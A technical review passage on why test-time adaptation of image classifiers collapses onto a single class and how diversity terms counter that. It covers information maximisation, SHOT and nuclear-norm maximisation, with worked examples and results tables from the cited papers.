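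Niu, Chen and colleagues provide evidence on the order of events in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025). They adapted a 50-layer network to ImageNet images with Gaussian noise and tracked two quantities in its features. "Inequity" measures bias as log K minus the entropy of the prediction for the batch's average feature. It is 0 when that prediction is spread evenly over the K classes and log K when it falls on one class. "Redundancy" measures how strongly the feature dimensions correlate with each other.

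Before any adaptation, prediction inequity and feature redundancy both rose steadily with noise across the five severity levels. During adaptation at level 5, inequity grew faster and faster from early on, while redundancy stayed roughly constant until it jumped at the collapse. At level 3, where adaptation worked, both remained stable. In this run the bias grew before the features degenerated, which favours the account of Nielen and colleagues for severe shifts. It doesn't settle what happens after tens of thousands of updates under a mild shift.

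### What speeds up collapse

A model's normalisation layers affect how it responds to different streams of data. Batch normalisation computes its means and standard deviations from the batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. Group normalisation computes them over groups of channels within a single image, and layer normalisation computes them over all the features of one input, so neither depends on the rest of the batch.

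Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, compared Tent on models with the three kinds of layer. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 5.

| Model | Normalisation | No adaptation | Tent, images sorted by class | Tent, corruptions mixed | Tent, one image per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 18.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
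| ResNet-50 | Group | 30.6% | 22.0% | 13.4% | 21.5% |
| ViT-Base | Layer | 29.9% | 47.3% | 16.5% | 47.7% |

**Small batches.** With one image per batch, the batch-normalised model's accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A single image gives a poor estimate of a whole domain's statistics, and this model's accuracy already dropped sharply at batch sizes below 8. Models without batch normalisation can also fail on single images. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) adapted a group-normalised network to noisy CIFAR-10 images one at a time. With both Tent and MEMO, the network soon predicted the same class for every image. MEMO minimises the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of an image. The researchers attribute the collapse to a few early images with high loss. With one image per batch, no other image can offset the update from a high-loss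 image.

**Class-skewed streams.** If every image in a batch shows the same class, subtracting the batch mean removes part of what identifies that class. This happens even without the entropy gradient, which adds to the problem because each update favours whichever class dominates at that moment. ViT-Base's average accuracy held up even on a fully sorted stream, but the results varied widely by corruption. Its accuracy rose on 12 of the 15 corruptions, for example from 47.4% to 69.3% on fog, and fell on the other three, including from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost. The group-normalised ResNet got worse on 11 of the 15, dropping from 33.6% to 1.8% on fog.

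Batch normalisation works less well when a batch mixes several corruptions, because no single set of statistics is correct for all of them. That can't explain why ViT-Base, which doesn't use batch normalisation, also fell from 29.9% to 16.5%. The mixed stream contained 50,000 images for each of 15 corruptions, making it 15 times as long as a run on one corruption, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of length.

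**Severity.** On the same mixed stream at level 3, Tent raised the accuracy of ViT-Base from 53.8% to 70.2%, so a long, mixed stream was not enough to make that model collapse under a milder shift. The group-normalised ResNet did fail at level 3, dropping from 54.0% to 33.1%, while the batch-normalised one gained slightly, from 39.7% to 41.1%. Tent also improved the batch-normalised ResNet and harmed the group-normalised one on an ordinary shuffled stream with Gaussian noise at level 5. Normalising without batch statistics protects a model against unusual streams, but not against a severe shift.

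The comparison is limited because the two ResNets started from different accuracies, and ViT-Base differs from both in architecture as well as normalisation. Results also vary between implementations. When Nielen and colleagues repeated these tests in 2026, Tent left a group-normalised ResNet-50 close to its starting accuracy of 31.4%, with 30.3% on the class-skewed stream, 32.1% on mixed corruptions and 30.8% with single images. Their vision transformer reproduced the earlier pattern. Its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 33.1% on mixed corruptions but rose to more than 51% in the other two settings.

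Niu and colleagues also recorded gradient sizes in their 2023 experiments. At level 5, the gradient norm of the group-normalised ResNet rose suddenly as the model began to collapse and then dropped almost to zero, while at level 3 it stayed in a stable range. They infer that noisy images with large gradients disrupt the adaptation, so they filter out such images and use sharpness-aware training. But collapse itself could also produce a spike. In the four-input example, whose inputs contain no noise, the push rises from 0.082 to about 0.15 shortly after the fourth input has crossed, then falls to 0.03 by the time b reaches 5.

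Longer runs give a small bias more updates over which to grow. When Kang and Guo ran Tent and two methods designed for vision-language models through all 15 corruptions without resetting the model, accuracy on the two CIFAR benchmarks was 10 to 52 points lower than with resets. *RDumb* (2023) reproduces the pattern with a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes in two dimensions. Under one shift, entropy minimisation reached a good solution and stayed there. Under another, accuracy first improved and then collapsed. Every update used all 300,000 samples, so small batches or sample order could not have caused the collapse.

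The adaptation weights in these experiments kept growing long after the collapse. On real images, however, the growth became apparent only after accuracy had fallen, so *RDumb* concludes that penalising large weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

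## How does rewarding varied predictions counter collapse?

Entropy minimisation scores each prediction separately, so a batch in which every picture is confidently classified as a cat can score as well as one with equally confident predictions of many different classes. A diversity term favours the second batch by rewarding a mean prediction that is spread over many classes.

### Information maximisation

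Information maximisation combines confidence and diversity in one quantity, which training makes as large as possible:

I = H(p̄) − (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The score is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the individual predictions. For the six pictures of cats, dogs and lorries in the first section, the healthy model scores 1.10 − 0.61 = 0.49 and the collapsed model scores less than 0.02, although the collapsed model did better under entropy minimisation alone.

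The same quantity has two other readings. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q and is zero only when they are equal. The first is

I = (1/B) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

so I is the average distance of the predictions from their own mean. This is the mutual information between the input and the predicted class, meaning the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the prediction. In a fully collapsed batch every input gets the same prediction, and I is zero, its lowest possible value.

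For the second reading, let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a share of 1/K. Since H(p̄) = log K − KL(p̄‖u), maximising I is the same as minimising

(1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + KL(p̄‖u)

Rewarding varied predictions adds a term to entropy minimisation that pulls the mean prediction towards equal class shares. Equal shares are the wrong target if some classes are more common than others.

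The criterion is much older than test-time adaptation. Bridle, Heading and MacKay derived it in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1992) to train classifiers without labels. They called its two parts "decisiveness" and "fairness". Krause, Perona and Gomes added a penalty on the classifier's complexity and allowed for prior assumptions about class sizes in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (2010). By 2020 several groups were using the criterion for domain adaptation.

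Bridle and colleagues warned that rewarding varied predictions doesn't necessarily lead to useful behaviour. One reason is that the reward depends only on the predicted classes, not the true ones. A model that labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" scores as well as one that gets them all right. Adaptation has an advantage over learning from scratch because the source model already connects most groups of inputs to the right labels.

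### The four inputs again

In the earlier example, four inputs had logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and training could change only their shared bias b. The first two inputs belonged to class A and the other two to class B. Entropy minimisation pushed b by +0.082 at the first step and eventually assigned all four inputs to A.

With two classes, the diversity term pushes b by

−log(p̄/(1 − p̄)) × average of p(1 − p)

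where p̄ is now the mean probability of A. At the start p̄ is 0.63, so the first factor is −0.51. The second is 0.183, and the product is −0.094. Together the two terms push b by −0.012, so the drift towards A reverses.

The result depends on the weight of the diversity term relative to the entropy term.

| Diversity weight | First push on b | Where b ends up | Inputs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
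| 0 | +0.082 | Keeps growing | 2 of 4 |
| 0.5 | +0.035 | Keeps growing | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | −0.012 | −0.35 | 3 of 4 |
| 1.5 | −0.060 | −0.56 | 4 of 4 |

A weight of 0.5 on the reward for varied predictions only delays the collapse. A weight of 1, which gives standard information maximisation, prevents the collapse but doesn't correct the prediction for the third input, whose probability of A settles at 0.54. A weight of 1.5 moves that input to B, its correct class, but would also have moved it to B if its correct class had been A.

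Collapse is also easier to prevent than to reverse. If b has already reached 5, a weight of 1 still lowers it, but only by 0.003 per step. If all four inputs had the same logit, the two pushes would cancel. Kang and Guo use this case to argue that mutual information can't prevent collapse once compression has made all the predictions alike. Their method, CAMA, therefore also pulls the mean prediction towards class frequencies estimated from the first few batches.

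That limit seems unlikely to apply in practice. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the bound on mutual information holds only if all features lie within 0.005 of a common direction, and the measured features spread at least 50 times as far. CAMA's own results support this. On the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, its calibration gave the second pull a weight of about 0.01 or less, leaving almost pure information maximisation. Accuracy on those corruptions rose from 11.9% to 24.6%, whereas Tent had halved it, and the model did not collapse on any of them.

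### SHOT

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, made information maximisation the core of a source-free method, SHOT. It has four steps:

1. Train the source model on labelled data with smoothed labels. The true class has a target probability of 0.9 + 0.1/K instead of 1, and every other class has 0.1/K, which encourages tight, evenly separated groups of features.
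2. Put the source data aside, freeze the decision layer and use the source feature extractor as the starting point for the target domain.
3. Give every target input a pseudo-label, and renew these labels once per pass through the data.
4. Train the feature extractor to minimise the mean entropy, minus the entropy of the mean prediction, plus a cross-entropy loss on the pseudo-labels. That last loss has a weight of 0.3 on the object benchmarks.

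The frozen decision layer stands in for the missing source data. If target features resembled source features, this layer would classify them confidently and into varied classes. Liang and colleagues train the features until the outputs have those two properties. This doesn't guarantee that the features resemble source features, since a whole group of inputs can end up confidently in the wrong class. In their example, an input from the second of five classes has the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and training may force it towards the first class.

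The pseudo-labels are meant to catch such cases. SHOT computes a centroid for each class by averaging the features of all target inputs, weighted by their predicted probability of that class. Each input then takes the label of the nearest centroid, measured by the angle between the feature vectors. SHOT recomputes the centroids from these labels and reassigns the inputs once. The labels therefore depend on where an input lies among the other target inputs, as well as on which side of the old boundary it falls. If a shift moves all the features in the same direction, the centroids move with them.

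The ablation separates the parts. Office has 31 classes of office objects, and the VisDA-C figures are averages over the 12 classes.

| Training loss | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 79.3% | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy alone | 83.5% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and diversity | 87.3% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Centroid pseudo-labels alone | 87.6% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
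| All three (SHOT) | 88.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

Minimising entropy alone raised accuracy on two benchmarks but lowered it on Office-Home, which has the most classes. Adding the diversity term raised accuracy on the three benchmarks by 3.8, 15.0 and 17.1 points, and pseudo-labels added another 1.3 to 2.5 points. In 2020 this combination beat earlier methods that trained on the source data, the best of which had reached 67.6% on Office-Home.

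Liang and colleagues found that adding an entropy term to centroid pseudo-labels lowered accuracy, but adding a diversity term as well raised it above that of the pseudo-labels alone. Diversity therefore matters when entropy is part of the loss, though it isn't the only way to a good result, since the pseudo-labels alone did about as well as entropy and diversity together. The ablation measures accuracy, not the top-class share, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing collapse.

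The class-by-class results on VisDA-C suggest that rewarding varied predictions may lower accuracy on common classes. Entropy and diversity together raised accuracy on knives from 6.3% to 93.5% and on trucks from 8.0% to 51.1%. Accuracy fell only on cars (67.6% to 50.7%) and motorcycles (82.2% to 79.0%), the two most common classes in the target data. Pushing the classes towards equal shares of the predictions would have this effect, although other causes are possible.

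A journal version, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer*, keeps the two-part loss. It also trains the model to predict how far an image has been rotated, and adds a second training stage that passes labels from confident predictions to less confident ones.

### How much weight each term needs

SHOT gives the entropy and diversity terms equal weight. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization vs. Diversity Maximization for Domain Adaptation*, weight them separately. Their method, minimal-entropy diversity maximisation, still trains on labelled source data, and its loss is

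source loss + λ · (mean entropy on the target batch) − β · H(p̄)

The diversity term was still needed even with labelled data. Without it (β = 0), a digit classifier that Wu and colleagues adapted from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits assigned most of the handwritten digits to "1". With it, the predicted class frequencies came close to the true ones, which were even, and accuracy reached 98.7%. A network can classify the source data correctly and still collapse on the target data if it can distinguish the two.

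Wu and colleagues choose the weights λ and β in two stages. First they set β to zero and raise λ in steps of 0.1 until the mean entropy on the target data falls to 0.2 or less. Keeping that λ, they then train one model for each candidate β and pick the β with the lowest estimated target error. The estimate relies on held-out labelled source examples, so a source-free method can't use it.

One task from the Office benchmark, with source images from a webcam and target images from Amazon, shows why they keep λ small.

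| λ | Final mean entropy | Accuracy with β = 0 | Accuracy with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 43.1% | 53.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 49.8% | 65.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 62.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 68.1% | 72.3% |

Without the diversity term, accuracy fell with each increase in λ, the weight on entropy minimisation. With the term, accuracy was highest at a moderate λ of 0.3, which is also the value the rule gives. However, the comparison covers only one task and fixes β, the weight on diversity, at 0.2, which may have been too weak at λ = 1.0.

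On VisDA-C, Wu and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and varied β. With β = 0.2, the model almost stopped recognising two classes, with 1.6% accuracy on cars and 0.3% on trucks, and its average accuracy was 69.5%. The average rose to 79.4% at β = 0.3 and 79.6% at 0.4, then fell to 72.7% at 0.5. The useful range was therefore narrow and well below the equal weighting that worked for SHOT on the same benchmark. The labelled source data may account for part of the difference, since they already help keep the model from collapsing.

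Kang and Guo found a different pattern when they tried 18 fixed weights on CIFAR-10-C without source data. Each weight sets the strength of the pull towards the estimated class frequencies, which are nearly uniform. With weights below 1, accuracy was up to 54 points lower than with the best weight for the same corruption, but it fell only gradually as the weight rose above the best one. The weights that CAMA set automatically averaged 4.2.

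A diversity term isn't enough on its own either. The mean prediction can be balanced even when no single prediction is confident or correct. When Kang and Guo removed the mutual-information term from CAMA and kept only the term that balances the mean prediction, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell from 48.8% to 33.1%, below the unadapted model's 35.8%. On ImageNet-C it fell from 34.9% to 16.4%.

### Diversity in image segmentation

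The same limitation appears in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every part of an image. Open-vocabulary models take these classes from text prompts. In *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a CLIP-based model of this kind to a long sequence of corrupted photographs without resetting it. They counted a class as active if it received more than 1% of the predictions for small image patches. Under MLMP, an existing method based on entropy minimisation, the number of active classes fell from nearly 20 to between one and three within 500 steps.

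The diversity term is the entropy of the mean prediction over all patches in the batch. The method combines this term with an anchor, which compares the adapted model with a frozen copy of the source model. The anchor penalises a patch's features for moving away from the text feature of the class the frozen copy predicted, and for moving towards those of other classes. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions on corrupted images from the Pascal VOC collection, where 100% is perfect.

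| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 54.4% |
| MLMP | 9.7% |
| MLMP with diversity term | 44.4% |
| MLMP with anchor | 39.1% |
| MLMP with both | 63.4% |

The diversity term recovered most of what MLMP had lost, but the result was still 10 points worse than not adapting. The term keeps many classes in use but doesn't determine which patches should get which class. The anchor supplies that information, on the assumption that the source model's choices are mostly right. Doloriel and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor may limit adaptation when the domain gap is large. With both terms in place, the diversity weight needed little tuning once it was large enough. A weight of 0.5 led to collapse, while 1, 2 and 4 gave nearly the same results.

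### Small batches

All these methods estimate class frequencies from the inputs they have at hand, and a small batch gives a poor estimate. Suppose that K classes are equally common and that a perfect classifier is fully confident in every prediction. Each entry of p̄ is then the fraction of the batch that belongs to that class, which has a variance of (1/K)(1 − 1/K)/B. When p̄ is close to uniform, KL(p̄‖u) is about K/2 times the sum of the squared deviations from 1/K. Averaged over many batches, this gives

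KL(p̄‖u) ≈ (K/2) · K · (1/K)(1 − 1/K)/B = (K − 1)/(2B)

The perfect classifier therefore incurs a penalty for an imbalance that doesn't exist. Less confident predictions vary less, so the formula describes the worst case. For 200 images, the penalty is 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with 10 classes and 0.25 nats with 100 classes.

For 100 classes and four images, the formula gives 12.4 nats, more than the maximum of log 100 = 4.6, so the approximation fails. A fully confident classifier can assign at most four classes to four images, so it can't bring the penalty below log 100 − log 4 = 3.2 nats. In such a batch, the diversity term rewards giving different labels to two pictures of the same class, or being less confident in every prediction.

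CAMA corrects for this by multiplying the weight of its second pull by

B/(B + K − 1)

This factor is the weight the batch would have if we averaged its predictions with those for K − 1 imaginary inputs that already followed the target frequencies. For 100 classes, the factor is 0.67 with a batch of 200 images and 0.04 with a batch of four. Kang and Guo compared CLIP's accuracy with and without the correction, and the table gives the gain in percentage points.

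| Images per batch | CIFAR-10-C, 10 classes | CIFAR-100-C, 100 classes | ImageNet-C, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 19.3 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 11.2 |

With four images per batch on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 46.5% with the correction and 25.5% without it. The uncorrected version was less accurate than the unadapted model, so a strong diversity term can substantially reduce accuracy when batches are small.

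The correction leaves the mutual-information term at full weight, and with four images that term is almost the whole loss. Plain information maximisation was thus much less affected by the noise than the extra pull towards diversity was. The case of a single input suggests why. Its prediction is also the mean prediction, so the two entropies cancel and the mutual information has no gradient. Any additional weight on diversity would push that prediction towards uniform, whatever the image showed.

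A batch can also contain too few images even when it yields many predictions. Doloriel and colleagues found that adaptation was unstable with one or two images per batch, although each image contains many patches, but stable with eight. A single photograph usually shows only a few classes, so its patches are far from independent samples of the class frequencies.

Batch noise can also make predictions look less varied than they are. On VisDA-C, Wu and colleagues found an average H(p̄) of 2.25 at the best β, compared with 2.39 for the true class frequencies, and concluded that the predictions were less varied than the true classes. But they trained with batches of 32. If they also measured diversity on such batches, noise would lower a perfect classifier's average by about 11/64 = 0.17, from 2.39 to 2.22. In that case, the predictions may have been slightly more even than the true classes.

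Estimating the frequencies over more than one batch reduces the noise. *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the batch mean with a moving average of the predictions. It also rewards diversity only while diversity is below a preset threshold, so the reward stops before the predictions become completely even across classes.

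## What does maximising the nuclear norm do?

Information maximisation combines two entropies, and the result can depend heavily on their relative weights. *Towards Discriminability and Diversity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces both with a single quantity, the nuclear norm of the batch prediction matrix, which tends to be larger when predictions are more confident and when they are spread over more classes. The paper's method, batch nuclear-norm maximisation, trains the model to maximise this norm.

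### Singular values of a prediction matrix

A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of layers. Within a layer, every row is a multiple of the same pattern, and the singular value measures the layer's size. A batch's prediction matrix needs only one layer if every input gets the same prediction, but several large ones if the predictions form several distinct groups.

Three quantities follow from the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on:

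- The rank is the number of singular values above zero.
- The Frobenius norm is F = √(Σ σᵢ²), which is also the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
- The nuclear norm is N = Σ σᵢ.

The table gives these quantities for the six pictures of cats, dogs and lorries from the first section.

| | Healthy model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1.417, 1.096, 0.900 | 2.306, 0.063, 0.043 |
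| Rank | 3 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm F | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| Nuclear norm N | 3.41 | 2.41 |

The collapsed model has one large layer, the "cat" pattern, and two tiny ones. Its Frobenius norm is higher than the healthy model's, but its nuclear norm is lower. Maximising the Frobenius norm would therefore favour collapse, as minimising entropy does.

### How one number stands in for two

Cui and colleagues measure confidence with the Frobenius norm. For B inputs and K classes, it ranges from √(B/K), when every prediction is an even split, to √B, when every prediction is fully confident. With three or more classes, the norm doesn't always rise as entropy falls, although they state that it does. For example, the squared probabilities in (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) both add up to 0.5, but the entropies are 0.69 and 0.87. The norm is still highest, and entropy lowest, when every prediction is fully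 confident.

Their measure of diversity is the rank. When predictions are confident, rows for the same class are almost identical and rows for different classes point in different directions, so the rank roughly counts the classes in use. But the collapsed batch has rank 3 although it predicts only one class, because its rows differ slightly. The rank also changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The nuclear norm avoids both problems by counting each layer in proportion to its size.

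With D as the smaller of B and K, the quantities satisfy

N/√D ≤ F ≤ N ≤ √D · F ≤ √(D · B)

The step from F to N holds because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The step from N to √D · F is an equality only if all D singular values are equal, a condition Cui and colleagues interpret as diversity. The last step is an equality only if every prediction is fully confident. A model's predictions therefore have to be both confident and diverse to reach the overall maximum of √(D · B), which is 4.24 for the six pictures.

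They also argue that a larger N tends to bring a larger F, because each norm bounds the other. The bounds don't guarantee that F rises whenever N does. Going from the collapsed batch to the healthy one raises N from 2.41 to 3.41 but lowers F from 2.31 to 2.00.

For matrices with no singular value above 1, the nuclear norm N is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank, according to *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007). Cui and colleagues state this condition for the Frobenius norm instead of the largest singular value. The slip doesn't affect their method, because no singular value of a prediction matrix can exceed √B, so N/√B is still a lower bound on the rank.

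The loss is

source loss − (λ/B) · N

where N comes from a batch of target data and λ sets the weight. The singular value decomposition takes a number of steps proportional to B²K or BK², whichever is smaller. For a batch of 36 images and 65 classes, this is negligible next to the cost of running the network.

### Two inputs, then four

With two inputs and two classes, the predictions are (x, 1 − x) and (y, 1 − y), and the nuclear norm is

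N = √(x² + (1 − x)² + y² + (1 − y)² + 2|y − x|)

The first four terms sum to F², which increases as the predictions become more confident. The last term increases as the two predictions become more different. N is 1 if both predictions are split evenly between the two classes, 1.41 if both inputs are assigned to the same class with full confidence, and 2 if they are assigned to different classes with full confidence. Entropy is zero in both of the confident cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

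The same split exists for two classes and any number of inputs. The square of σ₁ + σ₂ is F² plus twice the product of the singular values, and for a two-class prediction matrix that product works out as B times the standard deviation s of the class A probabilities across the batch. So

N² = F² + 2B · s

In the earlier example of four inputs with a shared bias b, entropy minimisation began with a push of +0.082 and ended in collapse onto class A. Maximising N/B pushes b by only +0.004, because the spread part (−0.013) offsets most of the confidence part (+0.017). The bias drifts slightly towards the majority class and settles at about 0.26, which avoids collapse and classifies three of the four inputs correctly. Information maximisation also got three right, but it moved b the other way, to −0.35.

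### The square roots of the class counts

Suppose every prediction is fully confident and class k receives nₖ of the B inputs. Multiplying the transpose of the prediction matrix by the matrix itself gives a K × K table. Its entry for classes j and k adds up, over all inputs, the probability of j times the probability of k. No input has a positive probability for two classes, so every entry off the diagonal is zero, and the diagonal holds the counts nₖ. The singular values are the square roots of these counts, which gives

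N = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √n_K

A square root grows more slowly as its argument increases, so moving an input from a larger class to a smaller one raises the sum until the counts are as equal as possible. For 100 inputs and two classes, N is 14.1 with a 50/50 split, 12.6 with 90/10 and 10 with 100/0.

Cui and colleagues left this result implicit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derived it in *On the Equity of Nuclear Norm Maximization in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* and named the property "equity". They also added the missing step about confidence. The nuclear norm is convex, so it reaches its maximum over this set of matrices at a corner, where every row is fully confident. At least one maximum therefore combines full confidence with balanced class counts.

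Equity is a stronger requirement than using many classes. If four inputs are split 3/1 or 2/2 between two classes, the prediction matrix has rank 2 in both cases, but its nuclear norm is 2.73 for the 3/1 split and 2.83 for the 2/2 split.

### How the pull differs from that of the mean prediction's entropy

Like the nuclear norm, the entropy of the mean prediction is highest when the classes have equal shares, but the amount it gains from a step towards balance depends differently on how unbalanced the classes are. The table shows how much each quantity increases when one of 100 confidently classified inputs moves from the larger class to the smaller one.

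| Split before the move | Nuclear norm | Gain | Entropy of the mean prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 14.1 | 0.014 | 0.673 | 0.004 |
| 90/10 | 12.6 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| 99/1 | 10.9 | 0.364 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| 100/0 | 10.0 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.056 |

A weight can rescale either quantity, so only the growth within each column matters. From the first row to the last, the gain grows about 69-fold for the nuclear norm and about 15-fold for the entropy. Compared with the entropy, the nuclear norm therefore puts more emphasis on classes that have nearly disappeared and less on evening out classes that are already well represented.

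In this comparison whole inputs move, whereas training changes probabilities gradually. The softmax shrinks the gradient when a prediction is confident, so recovery can be slow even when the potential gain is large. When all the predictions are nearly identical, the direction of the norm's gradient also depends on tiny differences between them.

Small batches cause the same kind of problem as they do with the entropy. If a batch has fewer inputs than there are classes, the maximum is N = B, which requires a different class for every input. Office-Home has 65 classes, and Cui and colleagues used batches of 36 images. If the classes were equally common, such a batch would contain about 28 of them on average, and a perfect, fully confident classifier would average N ≈ 31. N could still rise by about 5, to 36, so maximising it rewards the model for assigning images of the same class to different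 classes.

### Does the method need prior knowledge?

Unlike the class-balancing constraints that Cui and colleagues compare it with, their method does not require the user to enter or estimate class frequencies, and they describe it as "free from any form of prior knowledge". But the square-root formula is largest when the class counts are equal, so the loss has a built-in bias towards a uniform class prior.

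Suppose 90 of 100 target inputs belong to class A and 10 to class B. A perfect classifier's predictions have a nuclear norm of 12.6. If a classifier confidently moves 40 of the A inputs to B, the norm rises to 14.1, although accuracy falls to 60%. Maximising the nuclear norm on the target data alone therefore favours the worse classifier.

Cui and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that the method may sacrifice some accuracy on common classes to improve rare ones, and they rely on the labelled source data to penalise incorrect diversity. This safeguard is indirect because the source loss uses no target labels, and it did not stop Wu and colleagues' digit classifier from collapsing.

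### Results on Office-Home

The four domains of Office-Home give 12 pairs of source and target. For each pair, Cui and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, with λ = 1, and averaged the results of four runs. Besides entropy minimisation, they tested maximising the Frobenius norm, which rewards confidence but not diversity.

| Target loss | Art to Clipart | Art to Product | Real-World to Art | Average of 12 pairs |
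|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source only) | 34.9% | 50.0% | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Entropy minimisation | 43.2% | 68.4% | 71.1% | 64.5% |
| Frobenius norm | 43.3% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.5% |
| Nuclear norm | 52.3% | 73.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% |

The Frobenius norm did no better on average than entropy minimisation, so the nuclear norm's extra 3.4 points probably come from encouraging diverse predictions rather than from measuring confidence differently. The nuclear norm's gains over entropy minimisation varied widely across the 12 pairs. It did 9.1 points better on Art to Clipart and 5.5 better on Art to Product, but 0.6 worse on Real-World to Art. That was the only loss, and without a measure of spread across the runs, we can't tell whether it is noise.

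Entropy minimisation was least accurate on the three pairs with clip art as the target, at 43% to 48%. Maximising the nuclear norm instead raised accuracy on these pairs by 5.3 to 9.1 points. Cui and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficult tasks having more images near the decision boundary, which entropy minimisation pushes into the larger classes.

To test this explanation, they measured a diversity ratio, which is the average number of classes predicted in a random batch divided by the average number present. A ratio below 1 means the model uses too few classes. On Art to Clipart, the ratio was far higher with nuclear norm maximisation than with entropy minimisation. The difference was smaller on Art to Product, where the gain in accuracy was also smaller.

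Maximising the nuclear norm also improved CDAN, which trains features so that a second network can't tell source and target images apart. Average accuracy was 65.8% with CDAN alone, 68.1% with entropy minimisation added and 69.4% with the nuclear norm added instead. The gain was smaller in semi-supervised learning on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 labelled images, where there is no domain gap. Accuracy there was 39.7% with the labelled loss alone, 40.9% with entropy minimisation and 41.6% with the nuclear norm.

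### Classes without labelled examples

The largest effect appeared on I2AwA, a benchmark whose source domain has 2,970 images in 40 animal classes and whose target domain has 37,322 images in those 40 classes and ten others. Cui and colleagues initialised the classifier's last layer from a graph of how the class names relate to each other, to give it a starting point for the ten unseen classes. They then applied the nuclear norm to the predictions over all 50 classes, with λ = 2.

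The accuracies below come from their 2020 experiments. The diversity ratios come from a longer follow-up, *Fast Batch Nuclear-norm Maximization and Minimization for Robust Domain Adaptation* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

| Target loss | Seen classes | Unseen classes | All images | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 87.5% | 7.2% | 70.5% | 0.839 |
| Frobenius norm | 87.7% | 9.2% | 71.1% | 0.852 |
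| Balance constraint | 85.9% | 22.3% | 72.4% | 0.945 |
| Nuclear norm | 88.3% | 39.7% | 78.0% | 0.951 |

Entropy minimisation nearly eliminated the unseen classes, which had no labelled examples, from the predictions. With the nuclear norm, the share of images assigned to these classes fell at first and then rose above its initial level. Accuracy on the unseen classes was 32.5 points higher than with entropy minimisation, with no loss of accuracy on the seen classes. It stayed between 38.6% and 39.7% for values of the weight λ from 1 to 4, compared with 31.7% for the previous best method.

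The balance constraint, an earlier method that enforces a minimum share for the rarer classes, achieved almost the same diversity ratio as the nuclear norm but much lower accuracy on the unseen classes. Its predictions were also far less confident, with an average entropy of 0.76 compared with 0.25. A classifier can therefore use the right number of classes but assign the wrong images to them, which the diversity ratio doesn't measure.

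Cui and colleagues describe I2AwA as extremely imbalanced and conclude that the norm is especially useful under imbalance. They mean imbalance in the labelled data, where ten of the 50 classes have no examples. The accuracies on seen classes, unseen classes and all images imply that about 21% of the target images belong to the ten unseen classes. Equal class shares would give these classes 20%, which is nearly correct for them as a group. The experiment shows that the norm can protect classes missing from the labelled data, but it doesn't test the method on target data with very uneven class frequencies.

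### Faster and larger batches

The decomposition becomes expensive when both the batch and the number of classes are large, and the algorithm sometimes fails to converge. In the 2021 paper, Cui and colleagues avoid it by replacing each singular value with the length of a column:

N ≈ sum of the D largest values of √(Σᵢ Aᵢₖ²)

where Aᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for input i. For fully confident predictions, the length of column k is exactly √nₖ, so the approximation has no error. For the six pictures, it gives 3.47 instead of 3.41 for the healthy model and 2.48 instead of 2.41 for the collapsed one. (The two-by-two formula printed in the paper adds up rows instead of columns, which would give every fully confident batch the same score.)

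For 1,000 calculations on random matrices with 100 inputs and 100 classes, the exact norm took 0.89 seconds and the fast version took 0.05. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 classes, they took 105.5 and 1.5 seconds. The speedup did not reduce accuracy, as the fast version averaged 68.3% on Office-Home and raised accuracy on the unseen classes of I2AwA from 39.7% to 43.6%.

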